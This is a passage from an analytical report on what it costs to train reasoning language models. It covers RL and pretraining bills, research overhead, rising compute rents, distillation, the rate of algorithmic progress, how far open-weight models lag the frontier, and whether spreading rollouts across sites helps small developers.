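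The university figure is for a single experiment. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a group at Berkeley, took 3,800 GPU-hours of RL on Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100. The group started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, so others had paid for the earlier stages. Open-RS3, another project on the same list, used 96 GPU-hours on an even cheaper chip. An ordinary research grant can cover such sums, but DeepScaleR's run used only about a fortieth of the GPU-hours that DeepSeek used for R1.

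### What MiniMax paid for M1

MiniMax was still an unlisted start-up when it released M1, an open-weight reasoning model, in June 2025. The RL stage ran on 512 H800 chips for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each. That is 1.75 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for R1. MiniMax reports that M1 matched or beat the original R1 overall. It fell behind R1's May 2025 update in mathematics and coding competitions.

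The bill was so low partly because of the model's design. Seven of every eight layers in M1 use a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. M1 needs about a quarter of the arithmetic that R1 does to write 100,000 tokens, which made it practical for MiniMax to use rollouts of up to 80,000 tokens. MiniMax also developed CISPO, the formula that Khatri and colleagues later adopted for ScaleRL. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO reached the same score as the rival formula DAPO in half the training steps.

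RL was a small part of what M1 cost, though. MiniMax started from a model it had already pretrained, with 45.9 billion active parameters, and first continued the pretraining on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The cost follows from the usual formula:

```
6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion  ≈  2.1e24 FLOP
2.1e24 FLOP on H800s at 30% utilisation  ≈  1.9 million GPU-hours
1.9 million GPU-hours × $2.07  ≈  $4 million
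```

The extra pretraining thus cost about seven times as much as the RL, not counting the original pretraining. A developer who copied the RL stage would need to start with a comparable model. Developers can now start with an open-weight model instead of paying for pretraining, but in 2025 MiniMax paid for its own pretraining.

The RL bill also covers only the run that worked. In MiniMax's first experiments, GRPO failed to produce long reasoning on the new design. Using controlled tests, the company traced the fault to the way GRPO ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much. It later found that small numerical differences between its generating and training software were stopping the scores from rising. MiniMax doesn't say what the experiments needed to find these problems cost.

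### Why the entry price is several times the final run

M1's RL accounted for 0.4% of MiniMax's research compute for the year. All of the company's final training runs, including pretraining, accounted for only 22.6%. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. They match each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, since a company pays for most of a model's compute before releasing it.

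These shares imply that for every dollar of final training, MiniMax spent about $4.40 on research compute in total, Z.ai $8.10 and OpenAI $10.40. The rest of the money went on trying out ideas at different scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that the companies never released. Small projects pay for failures too. Failed attempts added nearly half to the RL bill for *CantoneseLLM v2*.

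These multipliers are rough. The estimate for MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and that model accounts for a large part of the company's spending on final training runs. Z.ai's filing covers only the computing it rents from others, so its total research spending was higher than $216 million and the final-run share was lower than 12.3%. Final runs also make up a larger share of computation than of spending, because research tends to use chips less efficiently, with more failed jobs and idle time.

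A newcomer also wouldn't have to repeat all the work in a company's research budget, which pays for several products and for ideas that may never appear in any of them. But a single year's spending leaves out the cost of what the company learned in earlier years. Budgeting several times the cost of the final run is reasonable, though the multiple depends heavily on what the developer already knows.

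### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A developer some way behind the leaders ought to need fewer experiments. It can read papers that describe what worked, train on the outputs of stronger models, and study those models' behaviour for clues to how they were built. Even knowing that something is possible saves money on dead ends. If followers do need fewer experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute.

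MiniMax appears to fit. Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, and its share is more than twice OpenAI's, though most of that difference comes from its Hailuo video models. Without Hailuo's final runs, Denain and Wu estimate the share at 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That estimate is somewhat too low because they could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the research total. Z.ai doesn't fit at all, and its missing hardware costs make the mismatch worse. Denain and Wu conclude that data from three companies, with such wide margins of error, can't settle the question.

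The shares may be a poor test, because a company that saves money by copying a method can spend it on other experiments, which leaves the share unchanged. The totals are more informative. MiniMax produced a model comparable to R1, along with a line of video models, on a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's research compute. Much of that difference reflects OpenAI's larger models and wider research, so it doesn't measure how much MiniMax saved by copying methods. But MiniMax probably couldn't have got so far on that budget if it had needed to discover everything for itself.

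### How fast the leading labs' spending is growing

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and, according to the investment-research firm Sacra, $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Sacra also reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times the $4.4 billion it spent in the same months of 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at about 4 times a year, compared with about 3 times for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

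These totals all cover more than RL. They include the cost of serving customers, and the research part also covers pretraining and experiments. For Anthropic, research is still the larger part. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. That suggests it spent more than $4.5 billion, and perhaps around $6 billion, on research compute in those six months.

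At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $107 million a day on compute. A year of MiniMax's spending on research compute would cover 32 hours at that rate.

Some of the recent growth comes from higher prices. Anthropic's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to the company's prospectus (cited in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and it rose in the third. The third-quarter bill included $5 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which the company says costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About half of the quarter's compute was therefore unusually expensive, and the amount of computing grew more slowly than the bill.

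OpenAI's plans also point to slower growth. The company expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5 times a year, compared with 3 times a year from 2023 to 2025.

### The ratio of bill to budget

Whether smaller developers fall further behind depends on how fast their own budgets grow. If the leading lab's bill grows g-fold a year and the smaller developer's budget grows b-fold, then after t years:

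```
ratio = (bill today ÷ budget today) × (g ÷ b)^t
```

Suppose a frontier training run costs $300 million, the middle of the range worked out earlier for 1e26 FLOP, and a start-up has $30 million a year for compute. Today, the run would cost 10 times the start-up's annual compute budget.

| Bill grows (g) | Budget grows (b) | Example | Ratio changes each year by | Ratio after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
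| 4-fold | Not at all (b = 1) | Bill follows Anthropic's total spending; developer lives on a fixed grant | × 4 | 640 |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | Bill follows OpenAI's total spending; developer doubles its budget every year | × 1.5 | 34 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | Final runs grow more slowly than total spending; developer grows quickly | × 0.67 | 3 |

A developer that doubles its budget every year can still fall behind. In the third case it catches up, but only after nearly six years. A one-off saving, such as the 1.2-fold discount from dispersal, would lower the starting ratio from 10 to 8.3 without changing its growth rate.

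The right value of g for a final run is uncertain. A lab's total spending can grow fourfold because it has more customers or runs more experiments, while its largest training runs grow more slowly. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP is consistent with either fourfold growth or a lower figure. The ratio compares the developer's budget with the leader's newest run each year. It does not apply to a developer trying to match a model from a year or two ago, because the cost of doing so falls over time.

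Including the cost of experiments raises the starting ratio. If the start-up had to spend 4.4 times the cost of the final run in total, as MiniMax did, it would need about $1.3 billion and the ratio would start at 44. With OpenAI's multiple, the ratio would start at 104.

A b as high as 3 requires either fast-growing revenue or investors willing to pay. MiniMax and Z.ai raised money by going public, but Chinese developers generally have weak revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* notes that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

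The leading labs can also borrow on a scale that smaller developers can't. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was below $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind those plans. Anthropic signed long leases, and investors lent other companies the money to buy the chips and build the data centres. Broadcom and Google, which profit from selling the chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Their guarantees lowered the interest rate on most of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% on $24 billion that Broadcom backs, but asked for 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it doesn't back and that would be repaid last. A supplier has little reason to offer such a guarantee to a start-up renting a few hundred chips.

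### The price of compute in 2026

Higher rental prices raise g and reduce what a fixed budget buys. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* reports that the rental company RunPod charged $2.49 an hour for an H100 on 28 April 2026, above the $2 common in cost estimates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *why compute might get 10x more expensive*, says that spot prices, which customers pay without a long contract, have risen more than 40% since a low in February. That increase more than cancels a 1.2-fold saving from spreading a run across sites.

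Very large blocks of chips cost even more per GPU-hour. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, or about $11 per GPU-hour. Patel says this is roughly twice the spot price, which implies a spot price of around $5.60. Leading labs pay the premium because they need security for their models and customers' data, and enough chips together to use them efficiently. A developer that needs only a few hundred chips can avoid most of this premium.

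At $5.60 an hour, the 7 million GB300-hours of Beam's RL would cost about $39 million, compared with $14 million at $2. Reflection AI may have paid less under a longer contract. The hourly price is higher mostly because a GB300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100.

Patel argues that compute prices could rise tenfold or more. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while the leading labs' compute grows only threefold. If that continues, revenue per unit of compute must more than triple each year. Labs could use more of their chips to serve customers, but they want those chips for training better models. Higher profit margins could absorb the extra revenue only if they reached the mid-90s in percent by the end of 2027, which Patel finds hard to believe. Most of the extra revenue that margins didn't absorb would go to chip owners as higher rents.

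To support this, he calculates that if an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, the chip could rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, or about 15 times the spot price.

Patel expects manufacturers to struggle to supply more chips, although high rents would normally lead to more supply. He attributes the threefold annual growth in computing capacity to three factors that multiply together: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories, and 1.8 from AI taking over production lines that used to make chips for phones and other devices. A shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips will limit new factories until at least 2030. The takeover of existing lines must also end soon, because AI's share of one leading production process will rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Without the takeover, capacity would grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

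Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute costs are "plummeting" as chips and software improve, but that use is growing even faster than efficiency, so total spending keeps rising. The cost of a given piece of work can fall even as a chip-hour becomes more expensive, if the chip does enough extra work in each hour.

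Patel raises one objection himself. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a set of metals would become more expensive over the following decade. Ehrlich lost because high prices led people to find more supplies and substitutes. Patel replies that chip production responds to prices much more slowly than mining does, and that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

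One of his readers argued that software is a special case because an AI can do the whole job on a computer. Drug development requires trials in patients, which even a very clever AI can't speed up, so a chip can't do work worth a researcher's full salary there. The same reader thought that even in software, the value might fall from $250,000 to $50,000 once coding agents had taken over. Another reader pointed out that Chinese open-weight models offer similar services for a fraction of the price, which would limit what the leading labs can charge, and so what they can pay for chips.

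The weakest part of the argument is the tenfold revenue growth, which Patel says need not continue and which has since slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. At 47% a quarter, revenue grows 4.7-fold a year. If compute grows threefold a year, revenue per unit of compute would have to rise only about 1.6-fold, which would push prices up far less. Anthropic also lost about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters to price cuts and discounts, which suggests that competition already limits what it can charge. But scarce chips could also have caused the slowdown, since a company that can't get enough compute can't serve all its customers. Rental prices seem likely to rise further, but a tenfold rise within a few years would require AI to become much more valuable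 per chip than it is now.

If GPU prices did rise to $20 an hour, the increase would affect developers unevenly. The RL stage of M1 would cost $5.2 million instead of $534,700, and a university group on a fixed grant would get a tenth of the GPU-hours. Anthropic would also pay more for whatever it rented at short notice, but by November 2026 it had already committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. In Patel's scenario its revenue would rise too, because expensive chips make customers more willing to pay extra for the model that gets the most out of each hour.

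## How the cost of reaching a given capability falls

Matching what the leading labs had a year or two ago gets cheaper, even though their newest runs get more expensive every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It scores much higher on a broad multiple-choice exam than GPT-3, from 2020, although OpenAI trained both with about the same amount of compute.

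### Starting from someone else's weights

The largest saving comes from starting with a model that someone else has pretrained. Nvidia built its 253-billion-parameter reasoning model, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's pretraining run of 4e25 FLOP would take about 37 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, or $74 million at $2 an hour. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia's main RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours, which would cost $280,000 at the same price and take about ten days on the 576 chips it used. Nvidia's total bill was higher because it also paid to shrink Meta's model, pretrain it further and fine-tune it, but Meta had paid for most of the training.

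Many open-weight models have also been trained with RL. Someone who only wants the capability can download one of these models and pay nothing for training. More RL of the same kind adds little, as Prime Intellect found when two weeks of it raised QwQ-32B's AIME score by about two points. Further RL makes more sense for work the original developer didn't train the model to do, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

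The strongest free models are becoming too large for small developers to train. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At 1 byte per weight, a single copy fills the memory of 35 H100s, so it needs five servers of eight chips. At $2 per chip-hour, these cost about $1,900 a day, which covers one copy generating rollouts but not the chips to train it. A university group could afford a few days of this, but in practice such groups work with much smaller models.

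### Distillation

Small models gain most from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. (Strictly, the word means training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which outsiders seldom see.) In RL, the developer pays for many attempts that each teach the model very little, whereas a worked solution from a teacher gives the model something to imitate at every token.

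*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft distilled OpenAI's o3-mini into a 14-billion-parameter model. Microsoft fine-tuned the model on 1.4 million problems with solutions from o3-mini, a total of 8.3 billion tokens, and went through the data about twice. By the usual formula, that takes about 1.3e21 FLOP and costs $2,500 at 30% utilisation. A short RL stage then produced Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about 460 million tokens and under 1e20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used for distillation. The o3-mini solutions may have been the most expensive part, since they would have cost $33,000 at an assumed price of $4 per million tokens.

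On the 2025 AIME, the resulting models did about as well as the full DeepSeek-R1, which has nearly 50 times as many parameters. The 90 steps of RL raised the score on the 2024 AIME by more than 10%, partly by making answers longer, and further steps added nothing. Abdin and colleagues suspect that the model was already close to its best possible performance after fine-tuning, though they cut off answers at 31,000 tokens, which may have limited its score. They warn that AIME scores can differ by 5 to 10 points between repeated tests of the same model, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

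Distillation, in this case fine-tuning on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, brought Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra close to R1 but not past it. Nvidia needed the 140,000 hours of RL to beat R1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For its smaller models, RL did worse than distillation in preliminary experiments, as DeepSeek had also found, so Nvidia left out the reasoning RL. The smallest model scored 62.5% on the 2024 AIME after fine-tuning alone, while an ordinary Llama model of similar size scored 10%.

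A developer that only wants to match an older model can often skip the expensive reinforcement learning and train a smaller "student" model on the older model's outputs, but the student has to be large enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the results of distilling R1 into smaller models this way, using about 4 billion tokens of examples. R1 scores 79.8% on the AIME, while a 32-billion-parameter student scores 72.6%, a 7-billion-parameter one 55.5%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one 28.9%. One pass over those examples would cost only about $1,400 for the 32-billion-parameter student.

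Benchmarks like these probably overstate the benefits of distillation. In Epoch AI's comparison, it reduced pretraining compute several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems, so the saving depends heavily on the test. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts. The newsletter guesses, with low confidence, that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can use distillation to narrow the gap several-fold without closing it. It also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that good reasoning across many environments typically requires large-scale RL. Distillation may therefore save least on long agent tasks, where rollouts cost the most.

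### Better algorithms and better data

A developer without a teacher or borrowed weights also needs less compute each year for the same result, because training methods and data improve. The exact rate is unknown, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governing AI through compute, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI lists most of the published figures, including those from Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead measures the effect of individual inventions by experiment.

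| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Uncertainty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | Not comparable | Small experiments, extrapolated to 1e23 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | Mostly pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mostly pretraining |
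| The same, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | Mostly pretraining |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |
| Catch-up analysis, median | 16-fold | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 | Mostly pretraining |
| Catch-up analysis, weighted average | About 60-fold | As above | Mostly pretraining |

The disputed 60-fold figure comes from drawing a line, for each level of benchmark score, through the models that reached it with the least compute so far. The slope of each line gives a yearly rate. Because each line has only a few models, some slopes are absurd, such as a 30,000-fold fall per year at one level. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with around a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a fall of 5 to the 12th power, or 244 million-fold, per year. Outliers like these pull up the average of the slopes but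 barely affect the median, so the median of 16-fold per year is the safer estimate.

Critics attributed the result to a few wasteful early models, especially Grok 3. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16, so those models explain only part of the result. A stronger objection is that newer models do more reasoning before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use, where this method doesn't count it.

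The studies also disagree about what to include. A lab that trains on a stronger model's outputs looks very efficient if a study leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. Leaving it out is reasonable for estimating when a capability becomes affordable, as long as access to the stronger model is cheap, but not for estimating how fast the whole field is improving. The results also depend on the period studied. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning training improved results on three mathematics and science benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, while adding less than 20% to training compute, though longer answers accounted for about half the gain. A trend that runs through 2024 and 2025 includes that jump, which may not happen again.

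The low figure from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* matters most for small budgets. The paper attributes 88% of the measured gains to two changes, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both improve efficiency more in larger runs. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. If most progress is like this, a lab that multiplies its compute every year gets large efficiency gains, while a developer with a fixed budget gets smaller ones. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP and the conclusion extends to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also didn't test better data, which may account for much of recent progress and which a small developer can often download.

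None of these estimates is very informative about RL, because developers publish too little about their RL compute. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3-fold a year for everything after pretraining, without explaining it.

The price of using a model is separate from the cost of training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes about 3-fold of that to better algorithms. The rest comes from cheaper hardware and competition. A company can also cut its price by accepting a lower margin, or by training a small model for longer, which makes training more expensive. Cheaper generation lowers the cost of rollouts, but 5- to 10-fold a year is too optimistic an estimate of how fast training costs fall.

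### How long a small budget has to wait

Suppose reaching a capability costs C today, a developer can spend B, and the cost falls h-fold each year. The capability becomes affordable after t years, when the cost has come down to B:

```
C ÷ h^t = B
t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(h)
```

If C is $250 million, about what a run of 1e26 FLOP costs, and B is $2 million, then C/B is 125, and its natural logarithm is 4.83. The wait is 4.83 ÷ 1.10, or about 4.4 years, at h = 3, and 4.83 ÷ 2.30, or about 2.1 years, at h = 10. The table also includes a start-up with $30 million and a university group with $4,500, the amount spent on DeepScaleR's RL.

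| Budget (B) | h = 2.2 | h = 3 | h = 10 | h = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,500 | 13.9 years | 9.9 years | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| $2 million | 6.1 years | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| $30 million | 2.7 years | 1.9 years | 11 months | 6 months |

The start-up has 15 times as much money as the developer with $2 million, but at h = 10 it reaches the same capability only 14 months sooner. The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so uncertainty about h affects it more than most differences in budget do.

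These figures assume that h measures the yearly fall in dollar cost, but the published estimates measure the fall in FLOP. If rents for the same chips rise 40% a year, a threefold fall in FLOP becomes only a 2.1-fold fall in dollars, and the developer with $2 million waits 6.3 years. Newer chips that do more work per dollar would shorten that wait. If experiments bring a developer's total spending to 4.4 times the cost of its final run, as they did for MiniMax, it waits another 16 months at h = 3.

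The wait also grows if frontier training runs get more expensive and the developer's budget stays the same. If next year's leading run costs four times as much, a developer with $2 million will wait 5.7 years for that capability at h = 3, compared with 4.4 years for today's. The wait stays constant only if the developer's budget grows as fast as the cost of the leading runs.

### The lag of open-weight models

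Open-weight models follow the frontier far more closely than this. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) records when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Lags at release have been similar for years, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

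The lag is longer on some tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that some of those scores rest on only a few tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. That suggests open models are partly tuned to the public tests. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding.

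The formula suggests why even a six-month lag is much shorter than 4.4 years. With C at $250 million, a wait of 93 days lowers the required budget to about $190 million at h = 3, $140 million at h = 10 and $90 million at h = 60. Open-weight models with short lags come from companies that can spend on roughly this scale. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, and MiniMax and Z.ai each spend well over $100 million a year on research compute. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes Moonshot as competing with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI, but Moonshot is still large enough to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The three-month lag therefore measures how soon a small developer can download a capability, and gives very little evidence of how soon that developer could have produced it.

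The formula isn't a good guide to the first few months, though. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1's total training compute at 4e24 FLOP and makes a speculative guess of 4e25 for o1. A tenfold fall in 130 days would be more than 600-fold a year, which nobody expects to continue. More likely the cost drops sharply once, when followers learn that something is possible and can study or copy a model that does it, and then declines more slowly. If that first drop were fivefold and the later rate 3-fold a year, the developer with $2 million would wait 2.9 years. (It would be double counting to combine the drop with a rate of 16 or 60, since those estimates already include distilled models.)

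### What happens if the leaders stop sharing

All of this may depend on the leading labs' cooperation. Distillation requires a teacher model, and a lab can keep its best model to itself or sell it only to chosen customers. Starting from open weights depends on companies continuing to release them, and companies change their policies. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed, while Meta, once the most prominent advocate of open weights, moved towards closed models and then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. Governments could also restrict open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that US policymakers debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

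The objection is strongest for distillation. Without new teachers, followers would have to use RL to surpass the old ones, as Nvidia did, and pay for the rollouts themselves. Labs can make large-scale copying harder, but distillation takes little data. DeepSeek needed only 4 billion tokens of examples to distil R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. To stop copying completely, a lab would have to detect it within a small fraction of its traffic or give up a good deal of revenue.

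Followers can also build similar systems with very little help. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but had neither the details nor the code. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on a standard test, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly half the training compute. A protein model is a much smaller undertaking than a frontier language model, so the case shows only that secrecy about methods doesn't prevent imitation.

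If leaders closed off access, the cost of old capabilities would therefore keep falling, but more slowly. If h dropped from 10 to 3, the wait for the developer with $2 million would rise from about two years to more than four. That developer depends even more on the companies that release weights. If those companies stopped releasing them, it could keep using and training every model already published, since nobody can recall a downloaded file. But it would also have to pay for pretraining to get anything newer.

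## Who gains from spreading rollouts when money is the limit

A developer who can't afford a run today can wait for the capability to get cheaper or look for a cheaper way to do the run. Spreading the rollouts over many sites is one such way, but it cuts the bill only by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. It helps much more with finding chips, because the rollouts no longer need a giant data centre. Developers who have the money but lack a large site therefore gain more than those who lack the money.

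### Small budgets

The RL run behind DeepScaleR cost about $4,500 and took 3,800 GPU-hours, which one eight-chip server can supply in 20 days. A university group at this scale doesn't need a large site, but it may save money by renting chips by the hour in several places. Ruan and colleagues list prices for 16 H100s. Amazon's cloud charges $32 an hour for a fast cluster, with a one-day minimum, and the rental company Lambda charges $38, with a one-week minimum. Eight chips from each of two other providers, joined by an ordinary link, cost $27 an hour in total, with a one-hour minimum.

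A 48-hour experiment therefore costs about $1,300 on the scattered chips, $1,500 at Amazon and $6,400 at Lambda. The scattered chips are only 16% cheaper than Amazon's cluster, so the group could save nearly as much by choosing Amazon over Lambda.

Groups that already own chips can gain more by pooling them. Suppose five groups each have an otherwise idle server with eight H100s. Together the servers would supply 28,800 GPU-hours a month, which would cost $58,000 to rent. In three and a half months they would supply as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The groups would have to train a smaller model, though, because DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights don't fit in one server's 640 gigabytes of memory even at 1 byte each.

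A start-up with $10 million can buy 5 million GPU-hours at $2 each. That is about 7,400 chips for four weeks or 2,500 for twelve, so if it can't find a large cluster it can rent a smaller one for longer. But renting for longer doesn't lower the total cost. Reflection AI's main RL run for Beam took 7 million GPU-hours, or $14 million at the same price. A 1.6-fold discount from spreading rollouts would bring that run within the start-up's budget, but a 1.2-fold discount would not. Spreading rollouts can therefore make a run affordable in the narrow range of cases where the bill is slightly larger than the budget.

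But few start-ups can put all their money into one run. If the $10 million also has to cover experiments, and the start-up splits it as MiniMax did, about $2.3 million remains for the final run. Beam's RL costs six times that. A 1e26-FLOP run at $280 million costs 28 times the start-up's whole budget, and would still cost 23 times as much if everything were 1.2 times cheaper.

The discount is more useful to a start-up that trains smaller models. The RL stage of MiniMax's M1 cost $534,700. At that price, $10 million would pay for 18 runs, or 22 with a 1.2-fold discount, and the four extra runs are useful when the first attempts often fail.

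### Money but no large site

Suppose a government owns six sites with 10,000 H100s each and wants a model on the scale of 1e26 FLOP. If pretraining and RL take equal GPU-hours, each needs about 70 million, worth $140 million at $2 an hour. The RL would take 292 days at one site or 49 days across all six.

This assumes that the trainer fits at one site. Training took about 10% of the time in Moonshot's Kimi K2 run. At that share, the trainer would need 6,000 chips and would fit easily. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect gave 27% of its RL chips to the trainer. At that share, a 10,000-chip trainer could use the output of only 27,500 other chips, and the run would take 11 weeks. Either way, the government would finish at least seven months sooner.

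Pretraining would still take another 292 days at one site, unless the government started from an open-weight model or paid for fast private links between its sites, as Google has done. Smaller companies can be in this position too, as Cursor's multi-region run for Composer 2 shows.

For the largest labs, electricity can be the scarce input. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that five gigawatts is hard to supply in one place in the United States and easier to spread over several counties or states. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.7 kilowatts with the surrounding hardware and cooling, so five gigawatts would run about 2.9 million H100s. If the trainer took 10% to 27% of them, the largest single site in an RL run would need only 0.5 to 1.3 gigawatts.

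Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a more ambitious plan, a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects labs to build multi-gigawatt sites before they try this, so spreading out training may remain their second choice as long as they can get enough power for those sites.

Leading labs may also save more per GPU-hour than anyone else. Google reportedly rents 110,000 chips from SpaceX at twice the spot price. If smaller blocks in several places, rented at the spot price, served it as well, it would save about $450 million a month. The actual saving would be smaller, because part of the premium pays for security and such a large buyer would push up the spot price.

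### The discount expressed as time

A discount also brings forward the date when a capability becomes affordable. Suppose the capability costs C today and the cost falls h-fold a year. If dispersal makes each GPU-hour d times cheaper, a developer with budget B can afford the capability after t years:

```
C ÷ (d × h^t) = B
t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(h) − ln(d) ÷ ln(h)
```

The last term, the time saved, doesn't depend on the budget, so a university group and a start-up save the same number of weeks.

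| Discount (d) | Time saved at h = 3 | Time saved at h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 years (2 months) | 0.08 years (1 month) |
| 1.6 | 0.43 years (5 months) | 0.20 years (2½ months) |
| 2 | 0.63 years (7½ months) | 0.30 years (3½ months) |

A start-up with $10 million that wants a $250 million run must wait 2.9 years at h = 3 and 1.4 years at h = 10. The 1.2-fold discount shortens the first wait by two months and the second by one.

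Even these savings are overstated, because the discount applies only to RL. If pretraining makes up half the bill, making RL 1.2 times cheaper lowers the total by a factor of only 1.09. That shortens the wait by four weeks at h = 3 and two weeks at h = 10. A 40% rise in rental prices, about the increase in spot prices since February 2026, adds nearly four months at h = 3.

### Pooling contributed chips

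Contributors might also lend their chips for little or nothing, which would save more money than a discount, but a large RL run could take them a long time. If half of Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours went on RL, that stage took 123 million. Running day and night, 10,000 contributed H100s would need 12,300 hours, or 1.4 years, to do the same work. By then the cost of reaching the same capability would have fallen about fivefold at h = 3 and 25-fold at h = 10, so the contributors might have done better to wait.

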